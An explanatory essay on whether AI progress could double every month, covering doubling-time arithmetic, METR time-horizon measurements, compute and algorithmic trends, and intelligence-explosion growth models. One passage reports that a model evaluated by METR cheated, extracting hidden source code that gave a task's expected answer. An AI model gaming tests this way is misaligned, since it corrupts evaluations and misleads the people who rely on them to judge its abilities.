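# Could AI progress double every month?

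## What would it mean for AI progress to double every month?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems, especially the large language models behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, have improved so steadily over the past decade that researchers often describe the pace with a doubling time. This is how long a given quantity takes to double at its current rate of growth. The practice comes from older technologies. OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* (2020) compared its figures for AI with doubling times of two years for the density of transistors on a chip, ten months for DNA sequencing and six years for solar energy. On the common measures of AI, the doubling time now ranges from about three months to about a year.

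AI systems also do a growing share of AI research. If better AI speeds up research, and faster research leads to better AI, the doubling time might shrink. Whether it could fall to one month and stay there depends on what is doubling, because "AI progress" is not itself a quantity.

### From doubling times to yearly growth

A quantity with a doubling time of D months doubles 12/D times a year, so it grows by a factor of 2^(12/D) annually. Because D is in the exponent, short doubling times produce more growth than they seem to.

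| Doubling time | Doublings a year | Growth in a year | Orders of magnitude a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1 | 2x | 0.3 |
| 7 months | 1.7 | 3.3x | 0.5 |
| 4 months | 3 | 8x | 0.9 |
| 2 months | 6 | 64x | 1.8 |
| 1 month | 12 | 4,096x | 3.6 |

An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, or about 3.3 doublings. The columns are different ways of writing the same trend, and readers can switch between them in *Trends in AI*, a dashboard from the research group Epoch AI.

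The rows can be compared by their doubling rates or by their total growth after a year. Going from a four-month to a one-month doubling time is a fourfold speed-up, because a year then holds twelve doublings instead of three, but the results after a year differ by a factor of 512. "Speed-up" here always means the first comparison. According to the same dashboard, the computing power behind leading language models has grown roughly 10,000-fold since 2020. At one doubling a month, that growth would take a little over thirteen months.

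A doubling time also describes a trend across many models. Companies release models at intervals, so scores rise in jumps, and a single model that doubles some score a month after its predecessor is weak evidence that the score will double every month.

### Which quantity doubles

If a quantity now doubles every n months, it would have to grow n times as fast to double every month. For example, something that doubles once a year would have to grow twelve times as fast.

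The simplest candidate measure of AI progress is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model. It grows when companies buy more chips, buy better ones or run them for longer. Another is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach the same level of ability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that better algorithms cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. That is about nine and a half doublings in seven years, or one every nine months. At one doubling a month, the same gain would take less than ten months.

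Effective compute is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains that if a software improvement lets a developer reach a given ability with a tenth of the compute, the developer in effect has a compute budget ten times as large. Because the two quantities multiply, their doublings add. Suppose training compute grows 5x a year (2.3 doublings) and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x (1.6 doublings). Effective compute then grows 15x a year (3.9 doublings), doubling every 3.1 months. Monthly doubling would be only about three times as fast.

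That threefold figure can mislead, though, because software would have to provide all the extra growth if the supply of chips kept to its old pace. Algorithmic efficiency would then need to rise about 820x a year instead of 3x, roughly a sixfold speed-up. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the evaluation nonprofit METR, works through a milder case, in which effective compute grows twice as fast through software alone. Cotra estimates that algorithmic efficiency must then grow perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. (The inputs above give a figure nearer 3.5; Cotra's range fits a world where software supplies at least half of the growth.) The uplift, the factor by which AI tools raise researchers' output, must be larger still, maybe tenfold. One reason is that researchers also need experimental compute, the computing power used to test ideas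 rather than for final training runs or serving users. The same laboratory in the same year might therefore be fairly described as going twice, three times or ten times as fast, depending on whether the measure is effective compute, algorithmic efficiency or uplift.

Another common measure is the price of a given level of performance. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) converts a 280-fold fall in this price over two years into 4.1 doublings a year, or about one every three months. Prices fall for reasons besides better algorithms, including cheaper chips and competition between sellers, so this rate doesn't measure research progress alone.

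Time horizon is the measure closest to what an AI can do. It is the length of task that an AI completes with a given success rate, usually 50%, where length is the time a human expert takes. For *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR times skilled professionals on most of the tasks, then fits a curve that predicts an AI's chance of success from the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve crosses 50%. The tasks are mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and all are self-contained with clear criteria for success. An AI with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task in much less than two hours, and it may not be able to do everything a person can do in that time.

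The next table applies the rule to all of these, using round, illustrative growth rates. The figures for chips and training compute follow Epoch AI, and the range for time horizon follows Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*.

| Quantity | Growth in a year | Doubling time | Speed-up needed for monthly doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip performance per dollar | 1.5x | 20 months | 20-fold |
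| Anything that doubles yearly | 2x | 12 months | 12-fold |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3x | 7.6 months | 8-fold |
| Training compute | 5x | 5.2 months | 5-fold |
| Time horizon | 3.3x to 8x | 7 to 4 months | 7-fold to 4-fold |
| Effective compute | 15x | 3.1 months | 3-fold |
| Ability per dollar (fixed ability, falling cost) | 17x | 3 months | 3-fold |

Specifying which quantity doubles doesn't always settle what monthly doubling would mean, because some of the current rates are hard to estimate. Epoch AI's best guess for software progress across the whole of training is 10x a year, with a range from 2x to 50x. That range runs from a doubling every twelve months to one about every two, so a monthly doubling could be either a huge break with the past or a modest step. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2026) estimates a two-month doubling time, based on how quickly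 later models match an earlier one's ability with less compute. A reader objected in the paper's discussion that the result depends on a few models, including Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose makers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could beat them easily. The objection seems right if the aim is to track the best available methods, in which case the 3x figure is the safer illustration.

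### The same progress on different scales

The quantities discussed so far have a natural zero and a natural unit, so "twice as much" has a clear meaning. Doubling is harder to define for ability itself. The philosopher Toby Ord observes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the rating system that players use. But an Elo rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, and the ratio of two players' strengths gives the odds that one beats the other. If a program gains 120 Elo points every year, its rating grows linearly while its odds against a fixed opponent double every year, which is exponential growth. Both descriptions are accurate, and the chess results give no reason to prefer either.

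General measures of AI have the same problem. Epoch AI computes the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score for general ability, from many benchmarks (standard sets of test questions or tasks). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method, which places every model's ability and every benchmark's difficulty on one scale. A model scores 50% on a benchmark whose difficulty equals its ability, and the score rises along an S-shaped curve as ability increases. Adding a constant to all these numbers or rescaling them would fit the data equally well, so the zero and the unit are conventions. As with degrees Celsius, differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra the top score of 166 in September 2026, but a score of 332 would not mean twice the ability.

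Ho and colleagues found that the best models improved linearly, by about 0.55 units a year on their scale, and that this corresponds to exponential growth in time horizon, with a doubling every four to five months. By their formula, time horizon would double every month if models gained about 2.25 units a year. The gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5, which took OpenAI about two and a half years, is 1.05 units. Monthly doubling would mean a gap of that size every five or six months. This is a loose guide, since the formula comes from models with horizons of hours at most, but it is easier to picture than 4,096x.

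Efficiency gains call for similar caution, because more efficient software lets the same chips run more AI workers without making any of them better. Tadepalli separates efficiency from capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, and argues that neither can substitute for the other. Standard growth models imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli finds this implausible, probably rightly. If efficiency doubled every month, the AI workforce would too, but this may or may not lead to better ideas.

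Some measures can reach infinity without anything extraordinary happening. Ord's example is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to rate reliability. A machine that errs once in a hundred tries averages a hundred tries between failures. Halving the error rate doubles that average, and eliminating errors makes it infinite, even though reliability has risen only from just over 99% to 100%. Ord notes that time horizon is somewhat similar. An infinite time horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of tasks in METR's collection, but an AI could have that and still lack creativity or the ability to keep learning.

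This makes a one-month doubling time easiest to overinterpret when the measure is time horizon. It would also be hard to observe. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and a time horizon that started at 16 hours and doubled every month would reach about 65,000 hours, or some 33 working years, after a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are already getting harder to measure.

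### A steady month and a shrinking one

Exponential growth has a constant doubling time, whether that is a month or a decade. In faster-than-exponential growth, the doubling time shrinks. People often confuse the two because both curves look steep.

Suppose effective compute starts with its 3.1-month doubling time, and each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. After eleven doublings, or about 21 months, the next one takes just under a month. If nothing interferes, the doubling time keeps shrinking, and infinitely many doublings occur within the following ten months. On this path, effective compute doubles at a monthly rate only briefly before growing even faster. Growth can also accelerate without becoming infinite in a finite time. Ord describes a quantity that grows 10% in one month, 20% in the next, then 30%. If that pattern continues, the quantity first doubles within a single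 month in month ten and grows 110% in month eleven, but it remains finite at every date.

In a third pattern, the doubling time falls to a month and then stays there, so progress accelerates for a while and then follows a new, much steeper exponential. Both the acceleration and its end need a cause.

Three terms help explain how monthly doubling might start. Full automation of AI research means AI can do every task in AI research at least as well and as cheaply as human researchers. Self-sustaining acceleration is progress that keeps speeding up without growth in outside inputs such as human labour or chips. A software intelligence explosion is a rapid speed-up that comes from better AI software alone, with the stock of chips roughly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues stress that full automation doesn't guarantee either of the other two, because each new idea may be harder to find than the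 last.

Economists sum up that contest in one number, the returns to research effort (r), which is how many times software quality doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. After full automation, with chips held fixed, the doubling time shrinks if r is above 1 and lengthens if r is below 1. It stays constant only if r is exactly 1, which would be quite a coincidence. A steady one-month doubling time therefore needs another cause. Outside inputs might keep growing at just the rate that offsets the rising difficulty, which is roughly how today's steady trends arise, or the acceleration might reach a speed limit.

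Ord thinks AI progress likely has a speed limit, which comes from the generation time, or how long an improvement in AI takes to lead to better AI research. Generation time differs from doubling time. A feedback loop that takes two months and quadruples the quantity has the same one-month doubling time as a loop that takes one month and doubles it.

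## How fast is AI improving now, and is the pace rising?

Most of the quantities researchers track still take three months or longer to double, though several have been doubling faster since 2024. The best-known evidence is METR's record of time horizons, which begins with GPT-2 in 2019.

### How METR measures time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure. To time a task, METR usually pays professionals to finish it as fast as they can and takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, a kind of average that is less affected by one very slow attempt. These contractors know less about the task than an employee doing similar work would, so METR thinks its figures probably overstate how long an expert needs.

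An AI agent then tries each task six times. Automatic checks flag runs that look like cheating, people review them, and METR fits a logistic curve to the corrected results. If a task takes a human t minutes, the predicted chance that the AI succeeds is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where h is the 50% time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. With β = 1, the AI would succeed 80% of the time on tasks a quarter as long as its horizon and 20% of the time on tasks four times as long.

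The curve describes a mixture of tasks. GPT-5's horizon was a little over two hours on METR's original tasks. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always solved about a third, never solved another third and sometimes solved the rest.

### Doubling times since 2019

In January 2026 METR enlarged its collection from 170 tasks to 228 and recalculated the trend. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* gives these doubling times for the best models:

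| Models released | Original tasks | Enlarged collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 onward | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 onward | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 onward | 109 days | 89 days |

(The first row uses the original readings for models older than 2023, because METR didn't test those again.)

On either set of tasks, the recent trend is about twice as steep as the trend over the whole record. But the difference between the columns shows that these figures are imprecise. The new tasks cut the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised GPT-5's by 55%, though the models themselves had not changed. METR attributes most of the change to the choice of tasks. The 131-day figure also has a confidence interval of 107 to 161 days.

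Doublings may not all be equally hard. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans need. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. The best models' time horizons passed through this easier range as they rose from under 4 minutes with GPT-4 to 60 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. This may explain part of the apparent speed-up in 2024.

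It can't explain all of it. Claude Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes in November 2025, after 2.4 doublings in nine months, or one every 3.7 months. All of that growth was above 30 minutes.

Errors in the human times affect the estimated pace less than they affect the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and for guesswork about tasks that nobody finished. No version of the analysis changed the doubling time by more than 10%. But a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 either way. If every human time is wrong by the same factor, every horizon moves by that factor and the growth rate doesn't change. The analysis couldn't rule out that METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, which would make those tasks look shorter than they are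 and affect the growth rate.

Kwa and colleagues also found that an exponential curve fitted the data much better than a linear or hyperbolic one. A linear trend adds the same number of minutes every year, while a hyperbolic trend has a shrinking doubling time and reaches infinity at a finite date. But their comparison covers only models up to March 2025, so it includes little of the faster period. A single exponential no longer fits the record well. The data look more like two, with a doubling time of about seven months before 2024 and three to four months since.

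### Readings above 16 hours

The enlarged collection has only 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more. METR timed people on just five of those, and the times for the other 26 are estimates. Once a model solves nearly every task, few failures remain to show the task length at which its success rate falls to 50%, so small choices in the analysis start to matter. For example, METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) describes a statistical mistake whose correction cut recent models' horizons by up to 20% and earlier models' by less.

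The time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 was hard to measure precisely in February 2026. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, puts it at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The top of that range is more than three and a half doublings above the bottom, or about a year of progress at the recent pace. In May, METR put its warning about measurements above 16 hours on its website when it added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview.

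Cheating also makes time horizons harder to measure. When METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any public model it had tested in the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR treated such runs.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published results from a newer collection of tasks, many of them much longer and some requiring judgment. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months (about 110 days). This doubling time is the best current estimate, and it is a little slower than the 89 days found with the earlier collection. Because the tasks differ, the gap is weak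 evidence of a slowdown, but the new estimate is better evidence against the idea that the doubling time was already shrinking towards a month.

Models did worse on the judgment tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), when models had to design a new test for AI systems, METR's staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. One plausible reason is that companies now rely heavily on reinforcement learning, a stage of training that rewards successful attempts. It works best where a computer can check the result, as in coding and mathematics.

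AI may be improving more slowly still on real work inside companies. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares 80% time horizons on real tasks at OpenAI and Google with the horizons inferred from the same models' general scores. The inferred horizons are 33 times as long as the real-task horizon at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the one at Google. This gap doesn't necessarily mean that real-task horizons are growing more slowly, and METR itself expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude between kinds of work. But Naam also found that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than METR's trend would predict. Four months is a short record, but this finding is a good reason not to treat a 3.6-month doubling time as the pace of AI in general.

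### The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

The Epoch Capabilities Index covers more kinds of ability than time horizon. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the index began rising 90% faster in April 2024, and that growth in METR's time horizon sped up by 40% that October. The timing roughly matches the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* applied a similar test to four measures and found that three had sped up, all of them close to programming and mathematics. The 2024 acceleration was real, but it may have been mostly limited to areas like these.

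A more dramatic change seemed to come in April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. The company keeps its own version of the index, with internal tests added. Its models had been gaining about 15.5 points a year. Anthropic then fitted trends with a break at different releases:

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.9 |
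| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Whether time horizon would double every month depends on which row is used. While the index rose 15.5 points a year, time horizon doubled every three to four months, so each doubling came with a gain of four or five points. If that relation held, monthly doubling would require the index to rise about 47 to 62 points a year. The lower row is above that range, while the upper row would mean a doubling about every two months.

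One release isn't enough to decide between them. Anthropic's chart shows a rise of roughly 8 points in the two months from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, and a line between the two has a slope of 48 points a year. If Anthropic had announced the same model a month later, the slope would have been 32, and a month earlier it would have been 96. Mythos was also the first of a new and larger family of models, which could give a one-off gain without changing the rate of progress afterwards. Anthropic said at the time that it didn't know whether the steeper trend would continue. Its next model, Claude Opus 4.7, came out nine days later and was back on the earlier trend line.

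By autumn there were enough later models for a better test. METR concluded in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the pace of progress at the company had roughly doubled since October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's uncertainty range was about 1.3x to 3x and that the comparison period was March 2024 to October 2025. Cotra describes the comparison period as the preceding twelve months. The difference matters little if the earlier trend was steady.

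Part of the apparent doubling in pace could be a one-off jump. The recent trend on METR's chart is about 29 points a year. dprkay (2026) redrew the chart in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one, or about 25 points a year, also fits well. METR's analysis is evidence against a jump with no change in slope, so the acceleration looks real, but closer to twofold than to fourfold.

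Time horizons have not doubled every month either. If they had, starting from Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026, the best model would have had a horizon of about 1,500 hours, or 38 working weeks, by September. GPT-6 Astra's was about 40 hours, or one working week. Even if Opus 4.6's true horizon was 5.3 hours, the bottom of its confidence interval, reaching 40 hours took fewer than three doublings in seven months. METR tested the two models on different tasks, but that seems unlikely to account for the four missing doublings.

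There are two reasons for caution about even the twofold figure. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check it. Epoch AI's public index also shows no comparable speed-up. The scores rose from 154 for Google's Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 to 166 for GPT-6 Astra the following September, or about 14 points a year. That is close to the earlier rate on Anthropic's scale, although the two scales differ and Epoch AI's scores can shift when it adds tests or models. Perhaps Anthropic sped up more than the industry did, or its internal tests favour the skills it trains for.

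High scores also don't guarantee useful work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own offices. None of them, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index, met the standard the organisation sets for employees.

### Training compute, algorithms and chips

Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading models grows 4x to 5x a year, doubling every five to six months. But the best models may increasingly not be the ones with the largest training runs. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (机器之心, 2026) quotes Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, as saying that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records for ability, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, often far fewer. Outside estimates for GPT-4, released in 2023, are around 2 × 10^25, and growth of 4x a year from that level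 would have reached more than 10^27 by 2026.

If Anthropic has been advancing faster while staying well below the compute trend, its algorithms must have improved a lot. Common estimates of growth in algorithmic efficiency range from 3x to 10x a year, or a doubling every 7.6 to 3.6 months. The low end describes methods for reaching a fixed, fairly modest level of performance in the first stage of training. Higher estimates include later training and better data, which are harder to measure. No public data series shows whether the rate has risen in 2026. Cunningham and colleagues list the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside companies first among the biggest unknowns that companies could clear up by publishing data.

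Chip sales are easier to measure, and their growth has slowed. In *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026), Epoch AI estimates that the combined computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is now growing 2.5-fold a year, down from about sixfold in 2023, when it doubled every 4.6 months. Training compute can grow faster than the supply of chips for a while, but not indefinitely, if companies give single training runs a larger share of their chips or let the runs last longer.

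### What the perplexity figures add

Late in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each published a previously secret measure from pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. For each fragment of text, the model assigns probabilities to what might come next. Pretraining loss is the average negative logarithm of the probabilities it gave to the correct fragments, and perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Lower values of both mean better predictions. A loss of 0.9 means a perplexity of about 2.5, the same uncertainty as a choice among 2.5 equally likely options.

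OpenAI released pretraining loss figures for 13 models alongside a proposal to cap AI progress by perplexity. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to these figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

No other measure shows such a sharp acceleration. Researchers have found that loss falls by roughly the same amount each time effective compute doubles, at least over a modest range. A line seven times as steep could therefore mean that the effective compute in pretraining is doubling seven times as often as before. But it would be premature to divide 3.1 months by seven and conclude that the doubling time is now two weeks.

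Pretraining has probably sped up a good deal, but by less than sevenfold relative to a normal period, because the earlier line is unusually flat. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better than GPT-4, which was almost three years older. OpenAI made most of its progress between the two through later stages of training. It had a stronger pretrained model in GPT-4.5, from early 2025, which GPT-5.5 only roughly matched a year later. Some of the recent fall therefore just returns to a level OpenAI had already reached with a larger model. The post also reports Toby Ord's concern that the shape of the curve may be an artefact of the measurement, and OpenAI acknowledges that it tested on a small amount of text, taken from its own code. Still, GPT-6.2 Astra is far ahead of GPT-4.5, and OpenAI has an unreleased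 model that is better again.

Anthropic replied on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), which includes the company's own loss curve and explains what loss leaves out, above all reinforcement learning. The curve runs from the first Claude model in 2023 to three unreleased models from August, September and November 2026. According to 机器之心, the November model has a sharply lower loss, and its general score is well above that of Claude Fable 5.2, Anthropic's strongest public model. Each company measures loss on its own code, so only the slopes of the two curves can be compared.

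Kaplan's examples show how far loss and ability can diverge. The figures below give each model's loss and its score on Anthropic's index, taken from a table in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The index rose 22 points from GPT-4o to o3, about 17 months of progress at Anthropic's old rate, while the loss hardly changed. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) attributes much of the gain to reinforcement learning. GPT-4.5 has a far lower loss than o3 but scores 12 points worse. Anthropic's scores also rose with little change in loss, though by less: Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scored 130, 133 and 140 with nearly identical losses.

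Perplexity also has no useful doubling time. Even at the new rate, it would take more than four years to halve, and it can't fall below the level set by the inherent unpredictability of text. Calculating a doubling time requires first converting loss into effective compute, and neither company has published the information needed to do that.

### Why a percentage score has no doubling time

AI progress in 2026 looked fastest on ARC-AGI-3, a reasoning test in which the AI has to work out unfamiliar environments. When the ARC Prize Foundation launched the test in March, people could solve every environment, while the best models scored under 1%. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 70% on the standard setup.

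Taking 1% as the starting point, the score doubled about six times in eight months, or once every 1.3 months, though it cannot double again from 70% because the maximum is 100%. The failure rate fell from 99% to 30%, halving only every 4.6 months. The odds of success went from 99 to 1 against to better than 2 to 1 in favour, doubling almost exactly once a month. As with chess ratings, the answer depends on the scale. The starting point is also a guess. If the first models had scored 0.1%, the score would have doubled about every 25 days.

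This happens with every test that has a maximum score. The newsletter Understanding AI describes the pattern in MMLU, a multiple-choice test. GPT-2 scored 32%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and GPT-3 scored 44%. GPT-4 reached 86%, but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 scored only slightly higher, at 89% and 90%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a score much above 93% is impossible without cheating. Scores level off at the end because few questions are left to gain points on, and they rise steeply in the middle partly because many questions are similarly difficult. The Epoch Capabilities Index and time horizon were designed largely to avoid this problem.

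### Which quantities come near a month

| Quantity | Doubling time now | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon | 3 to 4 months | Faster since 2024, no clear change in 2026 |
| Algorithmic efficiency | 3.6 to 7.6 months | Probably speeding up, but poorly measured |
| Training compute | 5 to 6 months | Roughly steady |
| Computing power of new chips | 9 months | Slower than in 2023 |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | None (differences only) | About twice as fast inside Anthropic, less clear in public scores |
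| Pretraining loss | None | Falling much faster since early 2026 |

None of the quantities in the table doubles every month. Effective compute comes closest, though nobody measures it directly. If training compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 10x, effective compute grows 50x a year and doubles every 2.1 months.

METR's assessment of Anthropic allows another estimate of the doubling time. Suppose that equal gains on the index require equal numbers of doublings of effective compute, and that effective compute used to double every 3.1 months, as in the earlier illustration. At twice that pace, it would double about every month and a half. METR's range of 1.3x to 3x gives doubling times from 2.4 months down to about one month. A one-month doubling time is a stretch, because it depends on the top of an uncertain estimate and on a starting rate that could be wrong. But a doubling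 time of around two months at one leading company is quite plausible.

Whatever the true doubling time is, chips are unlikely to shorten it much further because their growth has slowed. Any further acceleration would have to come mostly from software.

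## How could AI that does AI research shorten the doubling time?

The idea that better AI would speed up the search for still better AI is more than sixty years old. Its early versions left out the main obstacle, which is that improvements tend to get harder to find.

### The early arguments

The best-known early version of this argument comes from the statistician I. J. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good imagined a machine that could far surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is one of those activities, this machine could design a better one, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Ord points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this relies on the unstated assumption that each new machine can design a better one still.

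Even with that assumption, Good's argument gives no doubling time, because each step could take a week or a century. The improvement from each step could also shrink. If every new machine brought half as much improvement as the one before it, machines would keep getting better forever, but the total improvement would never exceed twice the first.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (1985), Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of the theory of machine learning, estimated how AI could speed up the fall in the price of computing. The price was then halving about every four years, and Solomonoff assumed that the speed of this fall depends on how many computer scientists are at work. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the total has doubled and the price halves every two years. The same money then buys more artificial scientists, who make the price fall faster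 still.

Two equations describe this loop. Let c be the size of the whole community, human and artificial, with c = 1 at the start. Let x be the computing power that a dollar buys and s the yearly spending on artificial scientists. Then

dc/dt = s × x

d(ln x)/dt = 0.173 × c

The constant 0.173 is ln 2 divided by 4, so x doubles every four years while c stays at 1. For any positive spending, c reaches infinity at a finite date. If a year's spending at the starting price buys machines equal to the entire human community, that date is 4.6 years away. With a tenth of the spending it is 11 years away, and with a hundredth, 21.5 years. The date depends surprisingly little on the budget, mainly because the price of machines keeps falling.

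Solomonoff expected the community to be at least 100 times as large after 11 years, but not infinite, because infinite results in science usually mean that the equations have stopped being valid.

Ord gives a simpler version of the argument. Suppose AI researchers need two years to double the speed of computers. They then run on the faster computers, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. The total never exceeds four years. The doubling time falls below one month only near the end. The fifth doubling takes six and a half weeks, the sixth takes about three, and the sixth and all later ones together take a month and a half.

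The halving works only if every doubling needs the same amount of research as the one before. Ord objects that computer chips have needed ever more labour and capital to keep improving. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, had used a similar series with an 18-month first doubling, but later disowned it as a forecast. In the email *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument*, Yudkowsky (1998) called it an illustration of positive feedback. He saw no justification for continuing the 18-month doubling forever, or for assuming that AI researchers would have exactly the same abilities as human ones. He also thought the series was too pessimistic in one respect, because it counted only gains in speed and ignored gains in intelligence.

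### A model with diminishing returns

Economists who study innovation use a model in which ideas can get harder to find. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), who include researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, apply it to AI in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They focus on software because a company can put a better AI model to work on research almost at once, while better chips usually take years of manufacturing and construction.

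This kind of feedback has long existed in chip design, where better chips run better design tools. But people still did much of the design work, so faster tools sped up only part of the process. Chan and colleagues argue that AI could take over more of the work, until an improvement in software speeds up nearly everything that goes into the next improvement.

Let A stand for software quality and E for effective research labour, the amount of useful research work that people and AI do. The model is

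dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

The left side is the speed at which software quality rises. Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which determines the doubling time:

growth rate = E^λ / A^β

The exponent λ (lambda) measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make software quality grow twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, it grows only 41% faster, perhaps because researchers duplicate each other's work or have to wait for each other's results. The exponent β (beta, unrelated to the β in METR's curve) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. With the same researchers, each doubling of software quality divides the growth rate by 2^β.

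As long as people do the research, E grows mainly when companies hire. Full automation changes this. If the stock of chips is fixed, better software now supplies the extra labour, and Chan and colleagues assume that the two rise in proportion:

E = k × A

Here k is a constant. There are two ways to justify the assumption. Better software may let the same chips run more copies of an equally able AI, so that doubling efficiency doubles the number of researchers. Or it may make training more efficient, so that the same chips produce a more capable AI. The proportionality is then only a guess about how many ordinary researchers a better one would equal, and Chan and colleagues call it potentially questionable.

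Replacing E with k × A gives

growth rate = k^λ × A^(λ−β)

Each doubling of software quality now doubles the labour, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes new ideas harder to find, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. Growth accelerates if λ/β is above 1.

The ratio λ/β is r, the returns to research effort. Software quality A grows at a steady rate only if E^λ and A^β rise by the same factor. When research effort E doubles, E^λ rises by a factor of 2^λ, so A must double λ/β times for A^β to rise as much. So r is the number of times software quality doubles for each doubling of research effort.

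Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) illustrates the possible outcomes with a small example. At first a company has enough computing power to run one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same chips can then run two researchers. How quickly the next doublings come depends on how many papers each one takes.

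| Papers needed for successive doublings | AI researchers | Months each doubling takes | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 6, 18 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3, 4.5 | 0.63 |
| 2, 4, 8 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 2, 2 | 1 |
| 2, 3, 4.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 | 1.7 |

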